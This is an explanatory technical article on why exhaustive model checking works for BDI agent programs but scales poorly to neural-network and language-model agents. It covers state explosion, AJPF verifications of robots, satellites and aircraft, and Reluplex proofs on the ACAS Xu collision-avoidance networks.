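# Why exhaustive model checking works for BDI agent programs and breaks down for neural and language-model agents

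## What exhaustive model checking does and why state spaces explode

Model checking automatically checks whether a property holds in every state a system can reach. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson published the method in the United States in 1981, and Joseph Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award for this work. Engineers have since used model checking on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

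Researchers have also tried it on agents, with very uneven success. It works well on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that selects plans from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes a BDI agent for a pilotless aircraft whose decisions a model checker tested against the UK's Rules of the Air. The checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), runs such a program through all its possible executions. Agents that act through a neural network or a large language model are another matter. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no method that both covers whole plans and scales to plans that the agent makes up as it goes along. (Their search had holes: a later check turned up 11 eligible studies that they had missed.)

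Luckcuck attributes the difference to people being able to read the explicit statements and rules of a symbolic program, which a neural network lacks. This is part of the explanation. Another good part is the number of states, because a model checker has to get through them whether or not anyone can understand the program. How the states are counted depends on what the checker does with each one.

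### From an alarm clock to a proof

A model checker works on a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the transitions between them, one or more initial states, and a label on each state listing the facts that hold there. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) uses the example of an alarm clock with four states: "off", "on", "ringing" and "snoozed". A transition leads from "ringing" to "snoozed", but none leads from "on" to "snoozed", because an alarm can only be snoozed while it is ringing.

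A temporal property is a claim about how those facts change over a run. The most common form is G ¬bad, where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". For the clock, "bad" could mean that it is ringing and snoozed at once. Another common form is F goal, where F means "at some moment".

Explicit-state search checks "always not bad" by brute force. The checker keeps a store of every state it has seen and a to-do list of states whose successors it has yet to work out. Both start with the initial states. The checker takes a state off the list, tests whether it is bad, computes all its successors, and adds to both collections any successor that the store lacks. If it meets a bad state, it traces the path back to an initial state and prints it. That path is a counterexample, and engineers prize it, since it shows exactly how the system goes wrong. If the list runs empty, no reachable state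 is bad, and the property holds for every run, endless ones included. (A counterexample to "at some moment, goal" takes more work, since no single state refutes it. The checker looks for a path that enters a loop and misses the goal all the way round.)

The store lets the search finish after four states, even though someone could switch the clock on and off forever, in infinitely many patterns.

An exhaustive search finishes only if the set of reachable states is finite. If a counter starts at zero and goes up by one forever, it will obviously never turn negative, but the search can never confirm this because there is always another state to visit. The search could still find a bug. If a faulty counter turned negative at step 500, the checker would eventually reach that state.

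Even a finite state space can be too large to check, because the stored states must fit in memory and the search must finish in a reasonable time. For one widely used family of temporal properties, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the state graph, which can be enormous. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis suggest in their Turing lecture, *Model Checking*, that basic enumeration may be adequate for systems with about 10^6 states. Memory has grown a good deal since then, but the arithmetic that follows shows why this helps less than one would hope.

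### The count

A system with n yes/no variables has 2^n possible states. Each added variable doubles the number of states, so doubling a checker's memory makes room for only one more variable. Twenty variables give 1,048,576 states, close to the lecture's figure of a million, and thirty give about a billion. Sixty-seven give 1.5 × 10^20, and a checker that visited a million states a second would need about 4.7 million years to visit them all (own calculation).

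Combining components multiplies the number of states in the same way. A system of k components with m states each has up to m^k states. Ten of the alarm clocks running independently have 4^10 states, which is 1,048,576 again, and twenty have about 1.1 × 10^12. This growth is called state explosion, because adding one line to a system's description can double or quadruple the number of states.

These figures are upper bounds. Interactions between components can rule out many combinations, and the checker visits only the states that the system can reach. This sometimes makes the problem manageable, but not in general. Clarke and colleagues point to complexity-theoretic arguments that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case. Researchers have instead developed methods that work when the system has the right kind of structure.

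### Checking without visiting every state

Symbolic model checking represents a set of states with a formula instead of listing its members. With 100 yes/no variables, the set of states in which the first variable is true has 2^99 members, but its formula is just that variable. A binary decision diagram stores a formula as a graph in which each node tests one variable and identical parts appear only once. The checker also stores the transitions as a diagram, over the variables' current and next values. It starts from the diagram for the initial states, adds all their successors in one operation, and repeats until the diagram stops changing.

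Symbolic model checking can handle "10^20 states and beyond", according to the subtitle of Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990). The journal version (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) shows why, using a simple three-stage processor pipeline with four registers. With 12 bits per register, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. An 8-bit version needed a decision diagram of 42,000 nodes and about 22 minutes on a workstation of the day. The diagram for the transitions grew only linearly with the width of the registers, because a small, fixed number of signals, such as the carry in an addition, passes from one bit position to the next. Burch and colleagues add that the diagram would quickly have become unmanageable if the pipeline had been able to multiply. For one output bit of a multiplier, the diagram is exponentially large whatever the order of the variables. The number of states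 is therefore not quite the measure of difficulty, because decision diagrams exploit regularity in systems whose parts repeat and exchange little information.

Bounded model checking drops the full search and looks for a bug within a fixed number of steps. For two steps, the checker builds the formula

initial(s0) ∧ step(s0, s1) ∧ step(s1, s2) ∧ (bad(s0) ∨ bad(s1) ∨ bad(s2))

and hands it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a setting of yes/no variables that makes a formula true. Any such setting spells out a counterexample state by state. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory cells), hence up to 2^9510 states, in which this method found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. The method pays off when bugs lie close to the start and when the constraints let the solver discard large groups of settings at once. The price is the proof, since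 a clean result for 37 steps leaves step 38 open. There is a depth beyond which no first bug can hide, namely the longest of all the shortest paths between two states, but computing it is hard, and Clarke and Lerda note that the bounds people can compute are often quite large.

Abstraction removes detail from a model before the search begins. For example, suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres, and a pump adds one litre at a time, stops when the level reaches 900, and restarts only when the level is below 900. The property to check is that the tank never becomes full. With 1,001 levels and a pump that is on or off, the system has 2,002 states that are possible in principle. A first abstraction records only whether the pump is on and whether the tank is full, which leaves four states. Because 999 litres with the pump running leads to a full tank, the abstract system must include a step from "not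 full, pump on" to "full", and the search reports that the tank can fill. This counterexample is spurious, because the real tank never reaches 999 litres with the pump running. Splitting "not full" at 900 litres gives a six-state model that proves the property. Several software model checkers automate this loop. They check the simple model, try its counterexample on the real system, and refine the model if the counterexample fails there. The method works because most of what a system keeps track of, such as the exact number of litres here, has no bearing on the property being checked.

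When two events in a concurrent program lead to the same state in either order, the checker can often save more work by following only one order.

### Soundness and completeness

The six-state tank is an over-approximation, a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. So if no run of the model is bad, no run of the real system is either. The inference does not work in reverse, as the four-state tank showed.

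A sound verifier never declares a false property proven. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Explicit search of a finite system is both sound and complete. A single fixed abstraction is sound but incomplete, since it may return a spurious counterexample and leave the question open. Bounded checking is also incomplete, because it finds real bugs but proves nothing about longer runs unless it reaches the limiting depth. Much of the work on neural networks gives up completeness for speed but keeps soundness.

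Both guarantees apply only to the model. In his part of the lecture, Sifakis observes that engineers can generate exact finite models of hardware fairly directly, while for software they must first define what the programming language means and then abstract. For an agent, they must also model its environment. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the environment as designers modelled it and the one the system meets. If the modelled environment is wrong, a proof is still valid for the model but isn't useful.

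### Networks, language models and three things to count

A ReLU network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Every neuron is therefore either on or off for a given input. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns, the same exponential growth that makes state spaces explode. In the usual fully connected design, each neuron also takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, whereas neighbouring parts of the pipeline share only a few signals.

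A neural policy is a neural network that maps an agent's observed state to an action. The action changes the world, the network receives the new state, and the cycle repeats. Verifying the agent therefore means verifying a transition system that contains both the network and the world.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text from a fixed list, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, a network computes a probability for every token on the list. A sampling step draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different texts. In a language-model agent, some of that text consists of tool calls, and their results become part of what the model reads next.

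The number of cases to check can mean the number of states, inputs or trajectories, and people who argue about verification often switch between these meanings. States are the configurations the system can be in. Inputs are the values for which someone claims a property holds, such as all images close to a given photograph. Trajectories are complete sequences of states, actions and observations, one per run.

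The numbers of inputs, states and trajectories can differ enormously. A network that classifies one image at a time has a set of possible inputs but carries no state between images. A two-state machine that can stay or switch at every step has 2^100 trajectories of 100 steps, which is more than 10^30. Explicit search avoids exploring each trajectory separately because runs that reach the same state merge in its store of visited states. An agent whose next action can depend on the entire text so far loses most of this benefit, because different histories are different states and don't merge unless someone shows that the difference is irrelevant. Dantas and colleagues describe a state space that grows exponentially with plan length, and put the reach of systems verified this way at 5 to 30 actions.

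An exhaustive search of a neural or language-model agent would in principle end if the agent's runs had a maximum length, because its states, inputs and trajectories would then all be finite sets. In mathematics a network's inputs are real numbers, and there are infinitely many of them, but a digital computer has limited memory and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A language model also accepts only text of limited length.

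Finiteness guarantees that an exhaustive search would eventually stop, but the search may take far too long to be practical. A network that takes five 32-bit numbers has up to 2^160 inputs, about 1.5 × 10^48, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 5 × 10^31 years. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 configurations. Burch and colleagues could still verify the 12-bit pipeline, with its 1.5 × 10^29 states, because they could represent the states with a compact diagram instead of listing them. Whether an exhaustive check is feasible depends on whether the huge set has a short description that a computer can work with, and a neural network doesn't automatically have one.

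## BDI agents checked in full: the AJPF verifications of robots and aircraft

A BDI agent program is a short description of how an agent behaves. It lists the statements the agent can believe, the goals it can adopt and the plans it can follow, sometimes in a page or two of code. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have used AJPF to check such programs for rescue robots, satellites, cars and unmanned aircraft. The checks are exhaustive, but they cover less of the world than one might expect, and checking even programs this small can take over an hour.

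### One cycle of a BDI program

In each cycle, a BDI program reads the sensors, updates the agent's beliefs, selects a plan that fits the current beliefs and goals, and carries out the plan's next step. A belief here is just a statement in the program's memory, such as "the robot is at square (1, 2)".

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a robot that searches a grid for a person under rubble. They wrote it in Gwendolen, a BDI language in which every plan has the form

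trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and the body is a list of steps. One of the robot's plans applies when its goal is to leave the area. The guard requires the robot to believe that some other square is unchecked and to have no belief that a human is in its current square. The body then marks the current square as empty and moves the robot to the unchecked one. The robot achieves its goal only when it believes that it has found the human or that the whole area is empty.

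A state of this program is a snapshot of the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. An intention is a stack of steps that the agent has adopted but not yet finished. If several agents run together, the state covers all of them and their shared environment. The plans usually stay the same throughout a run, so they don't add states. On a 3 × 3 grid, the robot can be in nine places, can have marked any of 2^9 sets of squares as empty, and either sees a human or doesn't. That makes at most 9,216 combinations of these beliefs (own calculation), and the robot can never reach many of them.

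### Running the program every possible way

An interpreter written in Java runs the Gwendolen code, and AJPF runs this interpreter on a modified Java virtual machine, the layer of software that executes Java programs. An ordinary virtual machine follows one execution. The modified one, from a tool called Java PathFinder, saves the program's state wherever the program could continue in more than one way. It follows one option until the path ends or reaches a state it has already stored, then returns to the saved state and takes the next option.

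AJPF's property language has operators for what an agent believes, intends and does. If B stands for "the agent believes", one property of the search robot is

G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF proved this automatically. To handle "always" and "eventually", it turns the property into a small automaton and searches the combinations of program state and automaton state, so the number of states it searches depends partly on the property.

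AJPF executes the agent's actual code, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent that might not match it. Someone still has to model the agent's environment, and that model may be inaccurate.

### Checking beliefs instead of the world

Dennis and colleagues consider it impossible to verify an autonomous system exhaustively together with its real environment, which is continuous and unpredictable. They therefore prove a weaker claim. Instead of showing that nothing bad ever happens, G ¬bad, they show that the agent never believes that something bad happens, G ¬B bad. (They print the formula as "the agent always believes not-bad", which is stronger, since an agent with no opinion would fail it. AJPF's belief operator applies only to plain facts without a "not", so the weaker version is the one the tool can express directly.)

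This property is very weak on its own, because an agent that never formed any beliefs would satisfy it. The useful properties tie beliefs to actions. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever a car with a cruise-control agent accelerates, the agent believes that the car is a safe distance from the one in front.

The agent's beliefs still depend on its sensors. Dennis and colleagues read the code to list every possible perception, and replaced the sensors with a routine that picks a combination at random. AJPF explores every outcome of a random choice, so it checks the agent against every combination of the listed perceptions. This over-approximates the world. The cruise-control agent even had to handle a driver who was braking and accelerating at once, although Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

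With five yes/no perceptions, each cycle has 2^5 = 32 branches, so there are 32^3 = 32,768 possible histories after three cycles and more than a million after four. If the agent remembers only the latest values of these perceptions and is always at one of four stages in a plan, it has at most 32 × 4 = 128 different states. AJPF merges equal states in its store, so it never stores more than 128, however long the agent runs. If the agent instead kept a log of every perception, its states would never merge, and there would be 33,825 of them after three cycles, including the initial state (own calculations).

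Adding assumptions about the world can turn a proof about an agent's beliefs into a proof about what happens. AJPF proved that if the search robot never believes that it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the robot sees the person exactly when both are in the same square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays put. Together, these imply that the robot will find the person, which an automatic theorem prover confirmed for the 3 × 3 grid. The proof fails if the person can move, because the two could keep missing each other.

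### A robot, two humans and a hole

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies the method to a robot that should keep people from falling into a hole. Before the robot acts, a component called a consequence engine simulates each available action and scores the result. A fall into the hole might score 10, a collision 4 and a safe outcome 0. The engine selects the actions least harmful to humans, then narrows these to the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its destination. It may therefore deliberately bump into someone to prevent a fall.

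Winfield and others had already tried such an engine on small wheeled robots, some of which played the humans. The robot diverted a single endangered "human" every time, but with two in danger it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Since the physical world has potentially infinitely many states, the AJPF version used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each time step. The robot and two humans can be arranged on the 25 squares in at most 15,625 ways (own calculation). Dennis and colleagues give no state counts or run times for this case.

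AJPF proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because they sometimes did when the hole lay between them and the robot. It did prove, for both humans, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the robot never comes to believe that this human has fallen into the hole.

Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second did with probability 0.71875, even though the rescue property is true. This happened because of the robot's first move. It couldn't reach its destination at once, so it went to the closest safe square, in the far corner, before it could tell that either human was in danger. By the time the second human needed help, the hole blocked the robot's path. The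 engine looks only one action ahead, so its scoring could not account for this when it evaluated the move to the corner.

They also checked the engine without the grid. The test environment offered four abstract actions, and each could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 2^16 = 65,536 sets of forecasts (own calculation). AJPF explored them all and proved, for instance, that the engine selects an action forecast to put a human in the hole only if every other action is also forecast to do so. This result is much more general than the one for the grid, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate.

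### An aircraft that ranks its options

The aircraft agent mentioned earlier, which a model checker tested against the Rules of the Air, follows rules that someone wrote in advance. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) ask what such an agent should do when it may have to break a rule. They give it an ethical policy and verify that it chooses the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. An earlier conference paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, reports state counts and times for a prototype. The agent in that paper normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If no such plan applies, or the agent has tried them without success, it requests new ones from a separate planner.

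The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns the plan might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for worse violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If two plans tie, the agent compares how many violations each has at that rank, then at the next rank down, and so on.

In the scenario that AJPF checked, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the intruder matches it. The planner then offers three plans:

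| Plan | What it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | No collision with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | No collision with aircraft (4), no collision with objects on the ground (3), rule to stay above 500 feet (2) |

The agent tries the left turn first. If the intruder matches that too, the agent returns to base, because landing involves the same worst violation as returning, plus two others.

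AJPF checked four properties, one for each concern. Each requires that, if the chosen plan violates the concern, every untried plan violates it or another at least as serious. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the search covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states.

The count is small partly because the planner was a stand-in that returned a fixed list of plans. A real route planner could return many different lists, and the proof would have to cover them all. Dennis and colleagues leave open how well the approach scales. They also had to add beliefs to the program only so that AJPF could check them, which they consider undesirable because the additions could affect how the program runs.

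### How quickly the cost rises

The satellite programs in the 2018 paper give a better idea of how much computation verification takes, because their developers did not originally write them for verification. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster fails. The properties in the following table differ from row to row, so the comparison is rough. All of these runs used a dual-core 2.8 GHz laptop.

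| Satellite program | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, thrusters never fail | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites, forming a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, changing from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

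AJPF found cases that the satellite code didn't handle, even though the code had already been tested in simulation and on physical hardware. In one case, information about a broken thruster arrived after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues added plans to deal with these cases.

But the state counts are tiny compared with that of the processor pipeline Burch and colleagues verified. AJPF explored only about one to seven states a second in these runs (own calculation). To produce each new state, it must run a Java interpreter, which may have to carry out a chain of logical inferences about the agent's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues call the technology "very *slow*" and say this is the most urgent problem.

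The number of possible perceptions further increases the number of cases to check. The satellite program has eight formation positions. A satellite could be close to any of them, it could receive a plan for reaching any of them, and any of its three thrusters could be broken. If each of these 19 facts can be true or false independently, there are 524,288 combinations each time the agent acts (own calculation), not counting the fuel lines. Dennis and colleagues reduced the number by supplying only the middle position in the single-satellite runs. They also let perceptions change only when the agent takes an action, a simplification that treats reasoning as instantaneous. One property was still too computationally demanding to check with three unreliable thrusters, so they checked it with one.

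### Checking less at a time

Each added agent also multiplies the number of states, so it helps to check agents separately. Assume-guarantee reasoning does this by proving what each component achieves if the others behave as assumed, then combining the results logically.

Dennis and colleagues give the search robot a partner that lifts rubble. They prove separately that if the searcher finds a person, it eventually sends the lifter a message, and that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free. If messages always arrive, these two results imply that whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free, so the model checker doesn't have to search the combined states of the two robots.

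Checking the satellites separately keeps each search much smaller. The leader's check for the line formation had 1,381 states, and a follower's check had 472. A combined search of one leader and four followers could involve up to 1,381 × 472^4 states, or about 7 × 10^13 (own calculation, and only a crude upper bound, since the counts also depend on the properties being checked). Separate checks require extra assumptions about communication. Dennis and colleagues worked out the possible messages by reading the other agents' code, so their results don't cover unknown agents, corrupted messages or malicious senders.

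AJPF can also export a program's state graph to a faster checker, such as PRISM or the general-purpose model checker SPIN, so that the slow Java execution doesn't have to be repeated for every property. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which SPIN took 65 seconds to check a property that took AJPF nine hours. It also notes that the largest program in a published test of the exports had only 408 states.

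Yang and Holvoet themselves bypass AJPF. Their translator turns a specification in vGOAL, a logic-based language for specifying agents' decisions, into a transition system for the symbolic model checker NuSMV. It can also produce a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, for the model checker Storm. They prove that the generated models behave exactly as the specification prescribes.

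The test used three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse and compete for space. When each robot had one delivery to make, there were 1,799 states. The translator took 90 seconds, and NuSMV then checked two properties in under two seconds. When each had three deliveries, there were 45,743 states, the translator took almost seven hours, and NuSMV took 24 minutes. The number of states grew about 25-fold and the translation time about 277-fold (own calculation). Checking is now fairly quick, but generating the states still took about 94% of the total time in the largest case.

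Yang and Holvoet shorten the verification of harder cases by checking each robot separately and then checking all the robots together with a single goal each. With three robots and two kinds of delivery, the joint check needs only eight combinations of goals. Any error these checks find shows that the specification is faulty. Yang and Holvoet don't prove that the checks catch every fault, so finding no errors is useful evidence but doesn't guarantee that the specification is correct for the full list of deliveries.

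### What the proofs leave out

A proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't establish that those beliefs are true. If a sensor reports a clear road when there is a car ahead, the cruise-control agent can accelerate into it without violating the property that AJPF proved. The proof also leaves out the controllers that turn a decision into movement, so it still holds if the agent correctly decides to brake but the brakes don't work.

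Dennis and Fisher's main reply is that a more ambitious proof would only hide the problem. Any guarantee about the real world depends on a model of the world, and the model's assumptions end up buried in its code, where users and even the modellers may not notice them. A belief-level theorem makes these assumptions explicit, such as the one that the person stays put, so other methods can deal with them separately. In the cruise-control example, a different group had already proved that a formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues only had to show that their more complicated agent respected the formula's result, assuming the car calculates it correctly.

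They also argue that this is the right question for certification. The agent often replaces a human pilot or operator. Regulators already know the kind of control system underneath, but the decision-making is new, and they will want to know whether the agent decides as a competent human would on the same information. In slides for a 2015 workshop, Fisher said that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why.

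This is a good defence of the division of labour, but it depends on whether someone can establish the assumptions. Several of the satellite proofs assume that carrying out a plan always succeeds, and Dennis and colleagues admit that this is unlikely ever to be guaranteed. They would like to prove probabilistic statements instead. For example, a proof might assume that sensors and actions are each 98% reliable and conclude that, in 97% of cases, the agent avoids believing that it has reached a bad state. The export to PRISM is a step in this direction.

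The defence is less help with the ethical ranking, because no sensor test or physical analysis can establish that a ranking is right. In one example from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, so the agent turns off the runway and risks hitting some lights. The program listing gives the same four concerns with their ranks reversed, probably by mistake. Under the paper's rule, an agent with the listing's ranks would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft, and AJPF could presumably still prove that it always chose its best-ranked plan.

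In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) consider which properties an ethical system should have when some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They doubt that collecting the values of the people affected would guarantee a correct system, and call for a more systematic way to decide what to verify.

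## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a 300-neuron collision-avoidance network

The aircraft agent in the previous section avoided an intruder by following rules that a person could read. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, does a similar job, but an early prototype used neural networks, which contain no readable rules. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) nevertheless proved several properties of these networks for every input in a stated range. Researchers still use the networks to compare verifiers.

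The prototype consists of 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network turns these into five scores, one for each possible advisory. One advisory is "clear of conflict", and the others tell the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The advisory with the lowest score wins. Between the inputs and the scores lie 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50. (There are 45 networks because each handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose their separation in height.)

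### A safety rule as inequalities

One of the properties requires that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. To check this, a verifier needs numbers. Call the inputs x1 to x5 and the scores y1 to y5, with y1 for "clear of conflict". "Close and on a collision course" becomes a lower and an upper limit for each input:

l1 ≤ x1 ≤ u1, …, l5 ≤ x5 ≤ u5

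These limits describe a box in five-dimensional space. A counterexample is a point in the box for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score:

y1 ≤ y2, y1 ≤ y3, y1 ≤ y4, y1 ≤ y5

If the box contains no such point, the property holds.

Five 32-bit numbers have up to 2^160 combinations, far too many to test, as the first section showed. The box excludes many of these but still leaves too many. A standard 32-bit format has about 8.4 million numbers between 1 and 2, so five inputs confined to ranges like that would still have about 4 × 10^34 combinations (own calculation). Testing only a sample of them could miss a counterexample.

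### One calculation for infinitely many inputs

The way out is to group inputs by their activation pattern, the record of which neurons are on and which are off. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network that is small enough to take apart by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU neurons,

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(−x2)

and its output is h1 + h2 − h3. This always equals the larger of the two inputs.

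Suppose both inputs lie between 1 and 4, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 5. Since x2 is positive, the second neuron is on and the third is off for every input in the box. Only the first neuron can be either on or off, depending on the input. The output is (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 when it is on, and x2 when it is off.

In each case, we need to find the largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities. This is called a linear program, and computers can solve even large ones efficiently. The maximum is 4 in both cases, and these two calculations settle the property for infinitely many inputs.

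The same method works for an ACAS Xu network. If a verifier fixes the pattern of all 300 neurons, each neuron contributes one linear inequality, which requires its incoming sum to be positive or negative, depending on the pattern. The box adds ten inequalities and the comparison of scores adds four, making 314 in total. Any five input values that satisfy all 314 are a counterexample, and if there are none, no counterexample has this pattern.

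### Counting the patterns

On paper, 300 neurons have 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these can never occur, because there are only five inputs.

In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off where its incoming sum is zero, and this boundary is a straight line across the input plane. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, one fewer than the 2^3 on/off patterns of three neurons. Fifty lines cut it into at most 1,276 pieces, whereas fifty neurons have 2^50 patterns, or about 10^15.

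With five inputs, the boundaries are flat surfaces in five-dimensional space. A classical result in geometry says that 50 of them produce at most

C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

pieces, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 50. Within any one piece the first layer is linear, so the boundaries of the second layer's neurons are flat there too. They can cut the piece into at most another 2,369,936 pieces. After six layers the maximum is 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38.

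The next table applies this bound to networks with six layers of 50 neurons and different numbers of inputs (own calculations).

| Inputs | Maximum number of activation patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^60 |
| 50 or more | 2.0 × 10^90 |

Having few inputs therefore lowers the bound greatly. With 50 or more inputs, the bound is no better than 2^300, and even a tiny image supplies hundreds.

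Having only five inputs also makes it practical to split the input box. Halving all five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, and fewer neurons can switch inside each one. Halving every range for an image with 3,072 inputs would give 2^3072 boxes.

Solving 1.8 × 10^38 linear programs would still take about 6 × 10^21 years at a billion a second (own calculation). The bound covers the whole input space, and a small box normally contains far fewer patterns, but a practical verifier must also avoid checking those one by one.

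### How Reluplex postpones the cases

The obvious approach is to describe each neuron as a choice between two linear cases and have a general-purpose solver check the combinations, which in the worst case means solving 2^n linear problems for n neurons. Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

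Reluplex (short for "ReLU with Simplex") splits a problem into cases only when it has to. It builds on simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value, then gradually moves the values inside their limits while keeping all the equations true. It can set some variables freely, and the equations determine the rest. If a determined variable is outside its limits, simplex swaps it with a free variable that has room to move, and can then correct the out-of-range variable directly. If no free variable has room to move, the problem has no solution.

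A ReLU isn't a linear equation, so simplex can't handle it. Reluplex therefore gives each neuron two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. Linear equations connect the f values of one layer to the b values of the next. Reluplex keeps the rule f = max(0, b) separate, and may break it and repair it later.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has one input, two neurons and an output that always equals the input. It can be written as

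b1 = x, b2 = −x, y = f1 − f2

Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1, and the question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. A search could go like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small.
2. Raising f1 to 0.5 brings y up to 0.5. Every variable is now within its limits, but the first neuron breaks its rule, because b1 is still 0.
3. Raising b1 to 0.5 repairs the neuron. The equations then force x to 0.5 and b2 to −0.5.
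4. The second neuron is fine, since max(0, −0.5) is 0 and f2 is 0. So x = 0.5 is a solution.

The search never had to consider separately whether a neuron was on or off.

Now suppose we ask whether y can lie between 2 and 3. Raising f1 to 2 means raising b1 to 2, which pushes x above its limit of 1. Bringing x back within its limit breaks the neuron's rule again, and the same repairs repeat. Reluplex then splits the problem in two. If the first neuron is on, f1 equals x, so y is at most 1. If it is off, f1 is 0, so y is at most 0. Simplex finds no solution in either case, which proves that y can't reach 2. Reluplex didn't need to split on the second neuron, so it solved two linear problems instead of four.

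Reluplex can often avoid even this work by tightening the limits as it runs. Here, x ≤ 1 implies f1 ≤ 1 and hence y ≤ 1, which answers the question without a split. If the limits show that a neuron is always on or always off in the box, its rule becomes a linear equation and Reluplex doesn't need to split on it.

In real-number arithmetic, this method is sound and complete because it can split on every neuron if necessary. Doing so would again produce 2^300 cases. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, for reasons the next section explains.

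The ACAS Xu networks were far from the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many neurons, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. They proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never output it when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs leave the advisory the same. The networks were about ten times the size of any that earlier methods had verified.

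According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

### The queries in 2026

ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between neural-network verifiers. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per query, so that the whole set would fit into six hours.

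The tools α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 queries, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Vibecheck and PyRAT finished most of the hardest queries in under five seconds, but one took Vibecheck 18.1 seconds and another took PyRAT 25.4 seconds.

This is much faster than the days it took before, but better algorithms are only part of the reason. The three tools ran on a cloud machine with a modern graphics card, and their developers have known the benchmark for years. The leading tools also combine case splitting with fast methods for bounding a network's output, which the section on image classifiers describes.

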